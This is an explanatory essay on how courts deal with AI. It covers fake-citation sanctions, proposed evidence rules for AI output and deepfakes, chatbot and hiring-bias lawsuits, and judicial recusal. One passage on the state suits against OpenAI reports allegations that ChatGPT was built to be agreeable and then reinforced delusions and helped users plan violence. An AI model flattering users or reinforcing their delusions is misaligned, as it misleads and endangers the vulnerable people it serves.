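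Penalties for AI errors in filings range from a warning to removal from the case. In Michigan, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou found that the federal government had probably cited an AI-generated case in an immigration matter and told it not to do so again, Axios reported. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over fake authorities in one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case for using fictitious cases and holdings in three filings, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs, Law360 reported in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective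 Character'*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator. An expert told Law Times that this was the highest such figure in the country (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

Sparing the Delaware lawyer is humane, but it slightly weakens the promise. Courts require local lawyers partly so that someone they know vouches for the filing, and a lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline can still refuse to sign it.

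### Standing orders

Some judges thought Rule 11 was not enough. Days after the *Mata* filing became national news in May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, set a new rule for everyone who appeared before him. They had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. Other judges followed with standing orders, the written rules that a judge sets for one courtroom. Some required lawyers to disclose AI use, others required them to certify that someone had verified the citations, and a few banned AI from filings.

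Critics said from the start that these orders duplicate Rule 11. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases will probably sign a certificate just as carelessly. The orders also differ from judge to judge, so a lawyer with cases before five judges may face five definitions of AI. A disclosure requirement may discourage careful people from using AI, including those who can't afford a lawyer and have the most to gain from it.

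The orders made sense in 2023, because many lawyers didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, and a certificate told them. After more than 2,000 cases, few lawyers can still plead ignorance, though people representing themselves often can. Certificates also make punishment simpler, because a judge can more easily show that a certificate was false than that an inquiry was unreasonable.

Some courts have since moved away from special rules. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, after lawyers criticised it. In a policy that took effect in January 2025, Illinois's Supreme Court told its courts that they should not require disclosure of AI in pleadings, because whoever signs is responsible anyway. Asking for the full text of each cited decision, as Justice Masuhara does in British Columbia, seems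 better than either approach, because it exposes fake cases without requiring anyone to define AI.

### Answers read from a phone

On November 30, 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI when presenting an argument or during trial, according to *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). At a hearing in an employment case that month, the plaintiff's lawyer had consulted AI on his phone to answer nearly all her questions. She wrote that he went beyond using it to search the record faster and was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court", as *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports. She did not sanction him, and he told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. She changed her courtroom guidelines to "reflect what [the court]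 previously thought went without saying".

Rule 11 would have fit poorly here because it covers written submissions. Its official notes exclude points that first come up in oral argument, when lawyers may say things they would have dropped after more thought. That leniency makes much more sense for a lawyer who is thinking aloud than for one who reads out a chatbot's answer. Rosenstengel saw no sign that this lawyer had paused to ask whether the answers were right or even helped his client.

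The judge's ban is broader than her complaint. She distinguished between using AI to search the record and letting it make the argument, but her new rule forbids both, so a lawyer who uses AI search to find a page in a transcript is breaking it. The ban may do more harm to people without lawyers who struggle to follow a judge's questions in English. A rule against reading out AI-generated answers would have been enough to address what happened.

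### AI output offered as proof

A judge can check a legal argument by reading the cases it cites. AI-generated evidence is harder to check because the party offering it may be the only one who knows how the software produced it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a judge to decide whether an expert's method is more likely than not reliable before the jury hears the expert's testimony. It isn't clear that the rule applies when a witness who isn't an expert on a piece of software testifies about its output. For example, a detective might run a robber's image from a shop camera through facial recognition software, and prosecutors might have the detective, rather than an expert, tell the jury about the match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, spent three years on this gap and on deepfakes.

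Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to the machine. The version published in August 2025 covered any "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, except the output of basic scientific instruments. After public comment the committee narrowed this to artificial intelligence. Under the revised draft of May 2026, whoever offers AI output without an expert witness must establish that it

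- will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A party offering an AI system's result as evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. It will ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced the result, even if no expert then testifies before the jury. In exceptional circumstances, other proof may be enough, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show through such tests that the system seldom errs.

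The expert matters even when the error rate is low. Suppose the facial recognition program wrongly matches an innocent face once in 100,000 comparisons, and the detective searches a million photographs. The search will produce about ten wrong matches, so even if it also finds the robber, the odds are about ten to one that any given match is wrong. An expert can explain this to the judge. A detective who told the jury only that the software is 99.999 percent accurate would badly mislead them.

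Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn before seeking the second round of public comment that the revised version would need. The rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360 reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

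Much of the disagreement is about whether the problem exists yet. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the proposal's aim but warned that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because parties might read it as permission to do without an expert. The revised draft largely answers this concern by normally requiring an expert. In the meantime, defendants can use the Justice Department's position, because if Rule 702 already applies, prosecutors should have to meet it whenever a defendant objects to a match that no expert has explained.

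Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead treat AI statements as hearsay, which would keep them out unless an exception applied (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He notes that the hearsay rule would generally stop a police officer from testifying that a neighbour had identified the defendant as the culprit, but nothing squarely stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT did. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That isn't a strong objection, since the hearsay exceptions already admit statements by people who never testify. The bigger problem is that most exceptions rest on human motives, such as a patient's interest in telling a doctor the truth. For AI, a judge would often have to fall back on the general exception for trustworthy statements and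 ask whether the system is reliable, as under Rule 707. Bellin's approach would still help in easy cases like the ChatGPT example, where the testimony should stay out by default.

### Fabricated images, audio and video

A party offering a deepfake does not admit that AI made it. The current authenticity test in Rule 901 is easy to pass. A landlord who wants to play a threatening voicemail needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the voice is the tenant's, and his own testimony that he recognises it will usually do. The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), that would make the test stricter once there is a real reason to doubt the evidence.

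| Stage | Current rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord offers the voicemail | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | The same |
| Tenant says AI made it | No special showing | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, normally with notice before trial |
| Landlord responds | No higher standard to meet | Must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine |
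| Voicemail goes to the jury | Tenant can still call it fake | The same |

The tenant can't make the landlord prove anything extra just by claiming that the recording is a deepfake. But if the tenant produces evidence that it is, the landlord's word is ordinarily no longer enough, because an honest listener can mistake a good imitation for the real voice.

The tenant may have trouble producing that evidence. In September 2026 the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, listed facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata (the technical details stored with a file), inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of Capra's eight examples concern what anyone can see or hear in the item itself. The rest depend largely on the original file and its history, which the landlord controls.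 Without an early right to inspect the original, the tenant may fail at the first stage even with a good objection.

Listening more closely won't solve this. On October 15, 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic media. Both work on labelling AI content, so they have a professional interest in this alternative to detection, but companies rarely volunteer that their own products are this hard to police. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026), law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier write that the evidence rules assume judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic, or at least know when they can't.

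The committee has nevertheless decided to keep its draft in reserve, because courts have reported few deepfake disputes. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026, 931 replied and only fifteen had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. That is a reasonable ground for waiting, but the survey counted suspected fakes rather than actual ones. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction. The case also shows another weakness in the draft, which applies only to fakes made with generative AI. Nobody has shown that AI made those recordings, and a defendant who could prove that somebody had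 spliced a tape by hand would get no help from the draft. The committee is considering whether to cover all AI, but that would not help such a defendant either.

Courts also have to guard against the opposite tactic, casting doubt on genuine evidence because fakes are possible. Judges can already block some of these attempts. A federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to his own messages. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council updated its guidelines on AI and digital evidence, giving Canadian judges new help with both problems, according to Mach (2026) in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*.

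Neither American draft would cover a police officer's use of Copilot in an English assault case, because the American evidence rules mostly don't apply at sentencing. The officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the four-year sentence in place, Bot Mutiny reported. An American judge would have to rely on the defence to discover how such a statement was produced.

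### The standard judges set for themselves

The enforceable rules on AI are stricter for lawyers than for judges, although judges say they hold themselves to a higher standard. Judge Scott Schlegel told Axios that judges must be "much more thoughtful" about AI tools.

| | Lawyer in a US federal court | Federal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI output | Binding duty under Rule 11 | Advice in unpublished guidance |
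| Telling others about AI use | Compulsory before some judges | For the judge to consider |
| Using AI during a hearing | Forbidden in Rosenstengel's court | No published federal rule; Judge Porcelli has described doing research this way |
| Who acts on a mistake | The judge, with fines, costs or removal from the case | Usually a higher court, by changing the ruling |

According to Brinsa, a federal government lawyer whose filing contained fabricated law recently told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake. Judges Neals and Wingate gave much the same explanation for their own faulty orders.

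The best defence of treating briefs and rulings differently starts with the fact that only rulings can be appealed. If a brief cites a fake case, the other side has to spend money finding out, and the threat of a penalty is its main protection. When a ruling is appealed, the higher court decides questions of law without deferring to the judge below. It would also be unsafe to let parties seek sanctions against the judge, because every case has a losing side that might use that power. A judge facing a fine would have a personal stake in the case and might have to withdraw, so a party could get rid of an unwelcome judge by filing a motion.

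This is a convincing reason not to let litigants punish judges. But an appeal corrects only the case appealed, while Rule 11 is meant to deter future careless filings. Many mistakes also never reach an appeal, and the judge faces no penalty when one succeeds. Judges could still promise to do the same checking. Each order could certify that someone in chambers had read every cited case, without exposing the judge to a fine. The main objection to such certificates for lawyers is that they repeat what a signature already promises. That objection doesn't apply to judges, because no federal rule attaches a promise like Rule 11's to a judge's signature.

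## How courts rule on harm caused by AI

A judge who doubts a brief can order the lawyer to explain it, but courts have no comparable power over AI outside the courtroom. A judge can't ask a software company how its program ranks job applicants unless somebody has sued over the program. Even then, the judge can rule only on what the parties dispute.

### From harm to court order

Suppose a 50-year-old accountant applies for forty jobs online and is rejected for all of them, sometimes in the middle of the night. She suspects that software is screening out older people. A court can act on her suspicion only if she gets through five steps.

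To sue over harm from hiring software, a job applicant has to know that the employer used it. Surveys put the share of US employers using AI tools in hiring above 80 percent, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but few applicants have gone to court. Experts suggest that many never learn an employer used AI, and that suits over new technology are complicated.

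She may also have given up her right to sue. Many companies' terms of service contain an arbitration clause, under which users agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one at a time and out of public view. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these clauses. A federal judge refused to send customers of SuperGrok, the paid version of xAI's chatbot, to arbitration in a dispute over automatic renewals, because the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. A summary of that ruling accompanies Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Companies can easily fix a sign-up page, though, so later customers may have to arbitrate.

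Next, the plaintiff has to show that the law forbids what she says the company did. The judge tests this early, on a motion to dismiss, where the company can argue that the law doesn't apply to it. In the United States, the best-known defense is Section 230, a 1996 law under which a website generally isn't liable for what other people post there. Whether it protects chatbot makers is disputed, because a chatbot composes its own answers. Companies also argue that a chatbot's output is free speech, or that a vendor isn't responsible for what its customers do with its software.

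If she survives that, she reaches discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Until then she has only what she could see from outside, which may be little. In a lawsuit against Google over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl, according to Bot Mutiny, the complaint relies on a school's logs of what the girl typed on her Chromebook, and Gemini's replies appear only where she pasted or repeated them. Trade secrecy seldom blocks discovery completely in American courts, because a judge can let the other side's lawyers and experts see the material and forbid them to publish it. The accountant's lawyers may therefore learn how the program works without being able to tell other rejected applicants.

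She then has to prove that the program's bias harmed her, which it did not if a recruiter would have turned her down anyway. Finally, she has to ask for something a court can enforce, such as money or an order to change the program. At any point before judgment, the company can offer to pay her to drop the case, and if she accepts, no judge will decide whether the program was biased.

### Injury from chatbots

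Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two co-founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She alleged that Character Technologies' companion chatbot app, Character.AI, caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Moen (2026) traces the case through the court's docket in *ai chatbot lawsuits*.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. They also argued that the app is not a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless, but the law doesn't normally impose that liability for the ideas in a book or film.

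In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She held that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", and pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools.

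This distinction works well for a missing age check, but it is much harder to apply to the complaint that a company made a chatbot so affectionate that a child couldn't stop using it, because the alleged defect is the conversation itself. Conway's ruling left that problem for trial. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on October 15, so there will be no trial. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Another family's court filing describes a "global settlement" between the same defendants and many claimants.

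Three days before Garcia's case ended, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company was struggling for revenue as well as facing lawsuits. The lawsuits may therefore not be the main reason for the bankruptcy. In late 2025, the company had stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats with its characters. Lawsuits very probably influenced that decision, but no court ordered it. As of late October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

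On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. They also object to "cyberhacking agents", according to the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September.

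These suits rely on consumer protection law, which makes two of the steps easier. An attorney general never agreed to ChatGPT's terms of service, so an arbitration clause is no obstacle. A state also generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and can win by showing that the company misled the public about safety. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, but the free speech defence will be stronger against the claim that ChatGPT's agreeable manner is unlawful, because that claim, like Garcia's, is partly about what the chatbot said.

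Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and reform Facebook and Instagram to settle states' claims about children's safety, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. It settled in the middle of a trial over whether it had hidden or played down the harm. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, treats the new suits as an extension of the states' campaign from social media to AI. But the coalition is much smaller. Forty-two attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, while eight sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans. No court has ruled on the state suits against OpenAI yet, so they haven't forced the company to change anything.

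### Discrimination in hiring

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which sells human resources systems to employers. He says every employer rejected him. One application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing for that employer. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

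In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that the discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency. But the federal laws also cover "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be one if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. It made no difference to her that software did the rejecting, because treating software and people differently would, she wrote, "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

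Her best argument came from a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor sells employers a tool that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

Mobley's remaining theory is disparate impact, under which a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend the effect. The plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that the practice caused it. In the same court's *Mobley v. Workday* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty so that they could join the age claim. This kind of group suit, a collective action, includes only people who sign up, whereas a class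 action normally includes everyone who fits the definition. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, a law firm's blog, Workday had told the court that its system rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that alleged widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

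More than 15,000 people have joined the case. In June 2026 Lin also allowed applicants outside California to bring claims under California law, because Workday's alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. She let Mobley's side argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as career gaps. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

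The case now centres on causation. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to deny class certification and break up the age collective. By Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday says that two different companies built the three features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

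The similarity of the plaintiffs' stories is weaker evidence than it sounds. People join a lawsuit about rejections because employers rejected them, so their stories will be alike whether or not the software did anything. A useful comparison would include the applicants who succeeded. In a hypothetical example, employers with the feature on interview 20 percent of applicants under forty and 12 percent of older ones, while employers with it off interview 20 and 17 percent. The gap is eight points with the feature on and three with it off. If the employers are otherwise similar, the feature probably accounts for the extra five points.

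Nobody can calculate this without the applicants' ages. An expert might be able to estimate them from graduation years on résumés, such as the 1995 on Mobley's own, and so could a program that had never been told to consider age. The figure of 112 employers is still a real problem for the plaintiffs, because fewer than one in five of the employers in their accounts had switched on a feature they complain about, and an applicant whom no software scored has no claim against its maker.

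Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each member will have to sue alone, and few lawyers would take a case over one lost job against a company that says it never made the decision. So far Workday has not had to change its software.

### Wrong information from a company's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it replied that they could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy doesn't allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

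Without a lawyer, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers have no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

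Air Canada lost partly because it offered so little evidence. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on its contract terms without producing them. When it disputed Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare without giving its own, Rivers assumed that the airline's records would not have helped its case. Inferences like this let a tribunal decide a $650 dispute efficiently without discovery.

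The ruling against Air Canada is narrower than its fame suggests. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but it did not hold that a company must honour whatever its chatbot promises. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and found one wrong answer in 10,000 could argue that it had been careful, and the customer might lose. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. It ordered no change to the chatbot, although Air Canada had already told the customer that it had noted the problem so it could update the bot. Other customers who got the same answer had to bring their own claims.

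### Government decisions by algorithm

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The system combined records from many public bodies and compared them with a list of risk indicators. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and rarer indicators added more. A total above a fixed threshold could lead analysts to file a risk report. Investigators could use the report for up to 20 months, and the government did not automatically tell the person about it.

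In March 2018, a group of civil society organisations, supported by a trade union, sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system that linked government data to detect fraud. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges agreed with the government that fraud costs a great deal and that the state may link data to fight it. But the Convention allows an interference with private life only if it is proportionate to its purpose, and the government had kept the indicators, the model and the data used in each project secret. The judges could not tell how the system reached its results or whether it had guarded against bias, which was a pressing concern because the state had used it only in "problem districts". They held that the law lacked enough safeguards and declared that the provisions behind SyRI had no binding effect.

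Wisconsin's highest court had allowed the use of a secret formula in *State v. Loomis* because the defendant could at least check what went into his score. People whom SyRI flagged often didn't know they had a score. The Dutch judges also gave no weight to the state's claim that it had validated the model, because the state's secrecy left them no way to check it.

The court struck down SyRI's legal basis but didn't separately order the government to stop using the system. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, and the American Society of International Law describe the judgment as requiring the government to stop, which was its effect. The judges rejected the claimants' request that the state destroy the data it had collected. They also rejected a request to see the risk models, saying that administrative courts could deal with it. The government didn't appeal. Several cities,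 including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

### How judges learn the technology

Judges needed little technical knowledge for most of these rulings. Lin asked what work employers had given the software, and she could answer from Workday's own words. When the company denied recommending anyone, she quoted its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and its sworn description of a feature that grades applicants' skills from "strong" to "low". Ruling on cause takes more technical knowledge, because an advertisement can't show whether a program disadvantages older people.

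When ruling on harm caused by AI, judges depend mainly on experts hired by the parties. Each side picks someone who supports its position. This works if both sides can pay and can see the data. It worked less well in Mobley's case, where the expert had no data on applicants' ages.

An American federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. Judges seldom do, partly because the parties have to pay and partly because a jury may treat the neutral expert's word as final. A judge can instead appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject to the judge more privately and doesn't testify. The parties may not know what the adviser said, and litigants object to a judge's private use of a chatbot for the same reason. When record companies sued the file-sharing service Napster, the trial judge used a technical adviser to help her work out whether Napster could filter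 out copyrighted songs, and an appeals court approved in 2002. An order to change an AI system would raise similar questions for months or years after the trial.

In a tutorial, both sides explain the technology to the judge in open court before anyone argues about liability. Tutorials are common in patent cases, and William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, held one on climate science in 2018 in a suit against oil companies. They would also suit AI cases well, because they are inexpensive and the other side is likely to respond immediately to a misleading explanation.

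People and organisations that aren't parties to a case can submit arguments in friend-of-the-court briefs. In Mobley's case the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Lin reached the same conclusion without mentioning the brief, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, so it's impossible to say whether it influenced her. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, told the Dutch court that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights", above all for the poorest. The judges mentioned his support when they discussed the risk of bias. Such briefs bring in knowledge that the parties lack or would rather not mention, but their writers usually want a particular result, and nobody cross-examines them.

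### Whether judges who use AI judge it better

Ho and Martin think that judges need to use strong AI models to oversee lawyers who use them, and many judges who train their colleagues agree. For lawsuits over harm, this is an opinion, because no study has compared how judges with and without experience of AI decide such cases.

The closest example is *Oracle v. Google*, a 2012 case over whether Google had illegally copied parts of the Java programming language. Alsup, who presided, had written code as a hobby for years and studied some Java for the trial. When Oracle's lawyer emphasized nine copied lines called rangeCheck, Alsup said he had written code like it many times. His experience kept him from accepting an exaggerated claim about the value of those lines. It didn't settle the larger legal question, on which an appeals court reversed him two years later.

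Using a chatbot probably helps judges in a similar, limited way. A judge who has seen one give different answers to the same question, or agree with whatever the user suggests, will find it easier to believe that a chatbot reinforced somebody's delusion. But the judge won't learn from this whether Workday's software ranks a 50-year-old below a 30-year-old with the same skills, which only shows up across thousands of applications.

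Judicial ethics rules generally forbid judges to investigate the facts of a case themselves, so a judge who tries a chatbot at home to see whether it behaves as the family says would risk breaking them. The test would also prove little, because companies replace their models every few months and the judge would be talking to a different system from the one the child used. If the chatbot's behaviour matters to the case, it is better to have the company preserve the old version and let experts for both sides test it.

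### What lawsuits can and can't control

The main American suits have taken years without producing a final decision on whether an AI system caused harm:

| Case | Began | Main ruling so far | State in December 2026 | What the defendant had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | March 2018 | Law invalid, February 2020 | Final | Give up the system's legal basis |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | 2023 | Claims may proceed, July 2024 | Hearing in March 2027 | Nothing yet |
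| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | 2023 | Airline liable, February 2024 | Decided | Pay $812.02 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Most claims may proceed, May 2025 | Settled | Nothing by order |
| States against OpenAI | June and October 2026 | None | Pending | Nothing yet |

The two cases that ended in a judgment were the ones in which nobody had to prove how a model affects people. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the Dutch judges were reviewing a law. In both, the decision-makers also held missing evidence against the defendant, the only party able to supply it. Mobley's side may instead lose because it never obtained the information it needed. Judges could make suits like his more workable by doing openly what Rivers did. If a company chose not to keep the records needed to test its product for bias, they would infer that the test would have gone badly.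 This would be unfair to a company with a good reason not to collect the data, such as privacy, so the company should be able to rebut the inference with its own test.

Delay matters more for AI than for most products. Mobley's age claim covers applications since September 2020, and the tools will have changed a great deal by the time a judge decides whether they discriminated. People harmed by an old version can still be compensated, but employers learn less from the ruling about the version they now use. Court rulings also come after the harm. Requiring tests before sale, as the EU's AI Act will for hiring software, can in principle prevent it, but only if somebody checks the tests.

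Courts can address only the harms that somebody sues over. Companies such as Thomson Reuters, which sued the start-up Ross over copied legal material, and Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, can afford long cases. Moffatt could afford a short one because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal that doesn't require a lawyer. Most people with a few hundred dollars at stake don't have that option. Even a well-funded plaintiff can face an objection from the government. In Mississippi the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, has sued under the Clean Air Act over the gas turbines that power xAI's computers. According to Bot Mutiny, the US Justice Department has asked a judge to declare that the suit can't proceed over the government's objection, citing the military's use of xAI's Grok. If judges accept this argument, a government that depends on an AI company could protect it from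 other people's lawsuits.

Still, courts can compel evidence from companies that would not otherwise give it, which few other institutions can do. The public knows how Workday grades applicants, and that many employers had the disputed features switched off, because a lawsuit forced the company to answer. Outside auditors usually see only what a company agrees to show them, but a litigant who hides documents risks a penalty.

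Judges also have to give reasons. Other courts don't have to follow Lin's view that a vendor can be an employer's agent, but every company that sells hiring software can read it and ask its lawyers whether it could be liable too. A regulator's private warning wouldn't have that effect. Judgments bind governments as well as companies. When a few organisations challenged a law that the Dutch parliament had passed, a court struck it down and the state complied.

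Settlements give up part of this. The Meta deal shows that they can still achieve a lot when the trial is already under way and the plaintiff is a government, which has to defend the terms in public. Garcia's settlement came before any trial, and what her lawyers learned about Character.AI in discovery may never become public. Judges usually can't force the parties to keep litigating, but they can refuse to seal documents that have already been filed. Where a settlement needs their approval, as one involving children often does, they can also ask whether the company has fixed the danger to children who still use the product.

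## Whether using a company's AI creates a conflict of interest

Some of the companies in these lawsuits also supply the courts. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw to judges and has sued a rival for copying from it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the models inside many court tools and are regularly parties to lawsuits. No American statute deals specifically with a judge who uses a party's AI, so the general recusal rules apply.

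### When a federal judge has to withdraw

Under section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal judge must withdraw from a case if she has a financial interest in a party, has any other interest that the outcome could substantially affect, or personally knows disputed facts in the case. The parties can't waive these conflicts.

A more general part requires a judge to withdraw whenever her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". It applies even to a fair judge, because it depends on what a reasonable, informed observer would think. Under this part, the parties can agree to keep the judge if she first explains the problem on the record.

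The rule on financial interests covers ownership "however small", though not shares held through a mutual fund. In the *Cement Antitrust Litigation*, defendants found that Judge Muecke's wife owned stock in seven of the 210,235 members of a class of plaintiffs. He asked the federal judiciary's ethics committee, which suggested that he withdraw, and he did. An appeals court upheld his decision in 1982, and the Supreme Court could not review it because too few justices were able to sit. In 1988 Congress softened the rule. A judge who discovers such an interest after putting substantial time into a case can now sell it and stay on the case, unless the outcome could substantially affect its value.

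A federal judge who owns even one share of Microsoft cannot hear a case against the company, however little she uses its products. State rules can be looser. California generally lets a judge hear a case while owning up to $1,500 of a party's stock.

OpenAI and Anthropic are harder cases because Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A judge with Microsoft shares doesn't own part of OpenAI in the ordinary sense, so she would have to ask whether a case involving OpenAI could substantially affect her shares. One family's claim for damages almost certainly couldn't, but an order to destroy OpenAI's models might.

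Owning stock is the clearest link a judge could have to an AI company, yet judges still overlook it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that 131 federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held stock.

### Customers can usually stay

A company's customer doesn't own part of it, and judges may normally hear cases involving their bank, insurer or electricity company. The closest federal guidance to the AI question is Advisory Opinion No. 94 (published by the U.S. Courts), from the federal judiciary's Committee on Codes of Conduct, a group of judges who advise their colleagues on ethics. The opinion is about judges who receive oil and gas royalties, but it also reviews ordinary business dealings.

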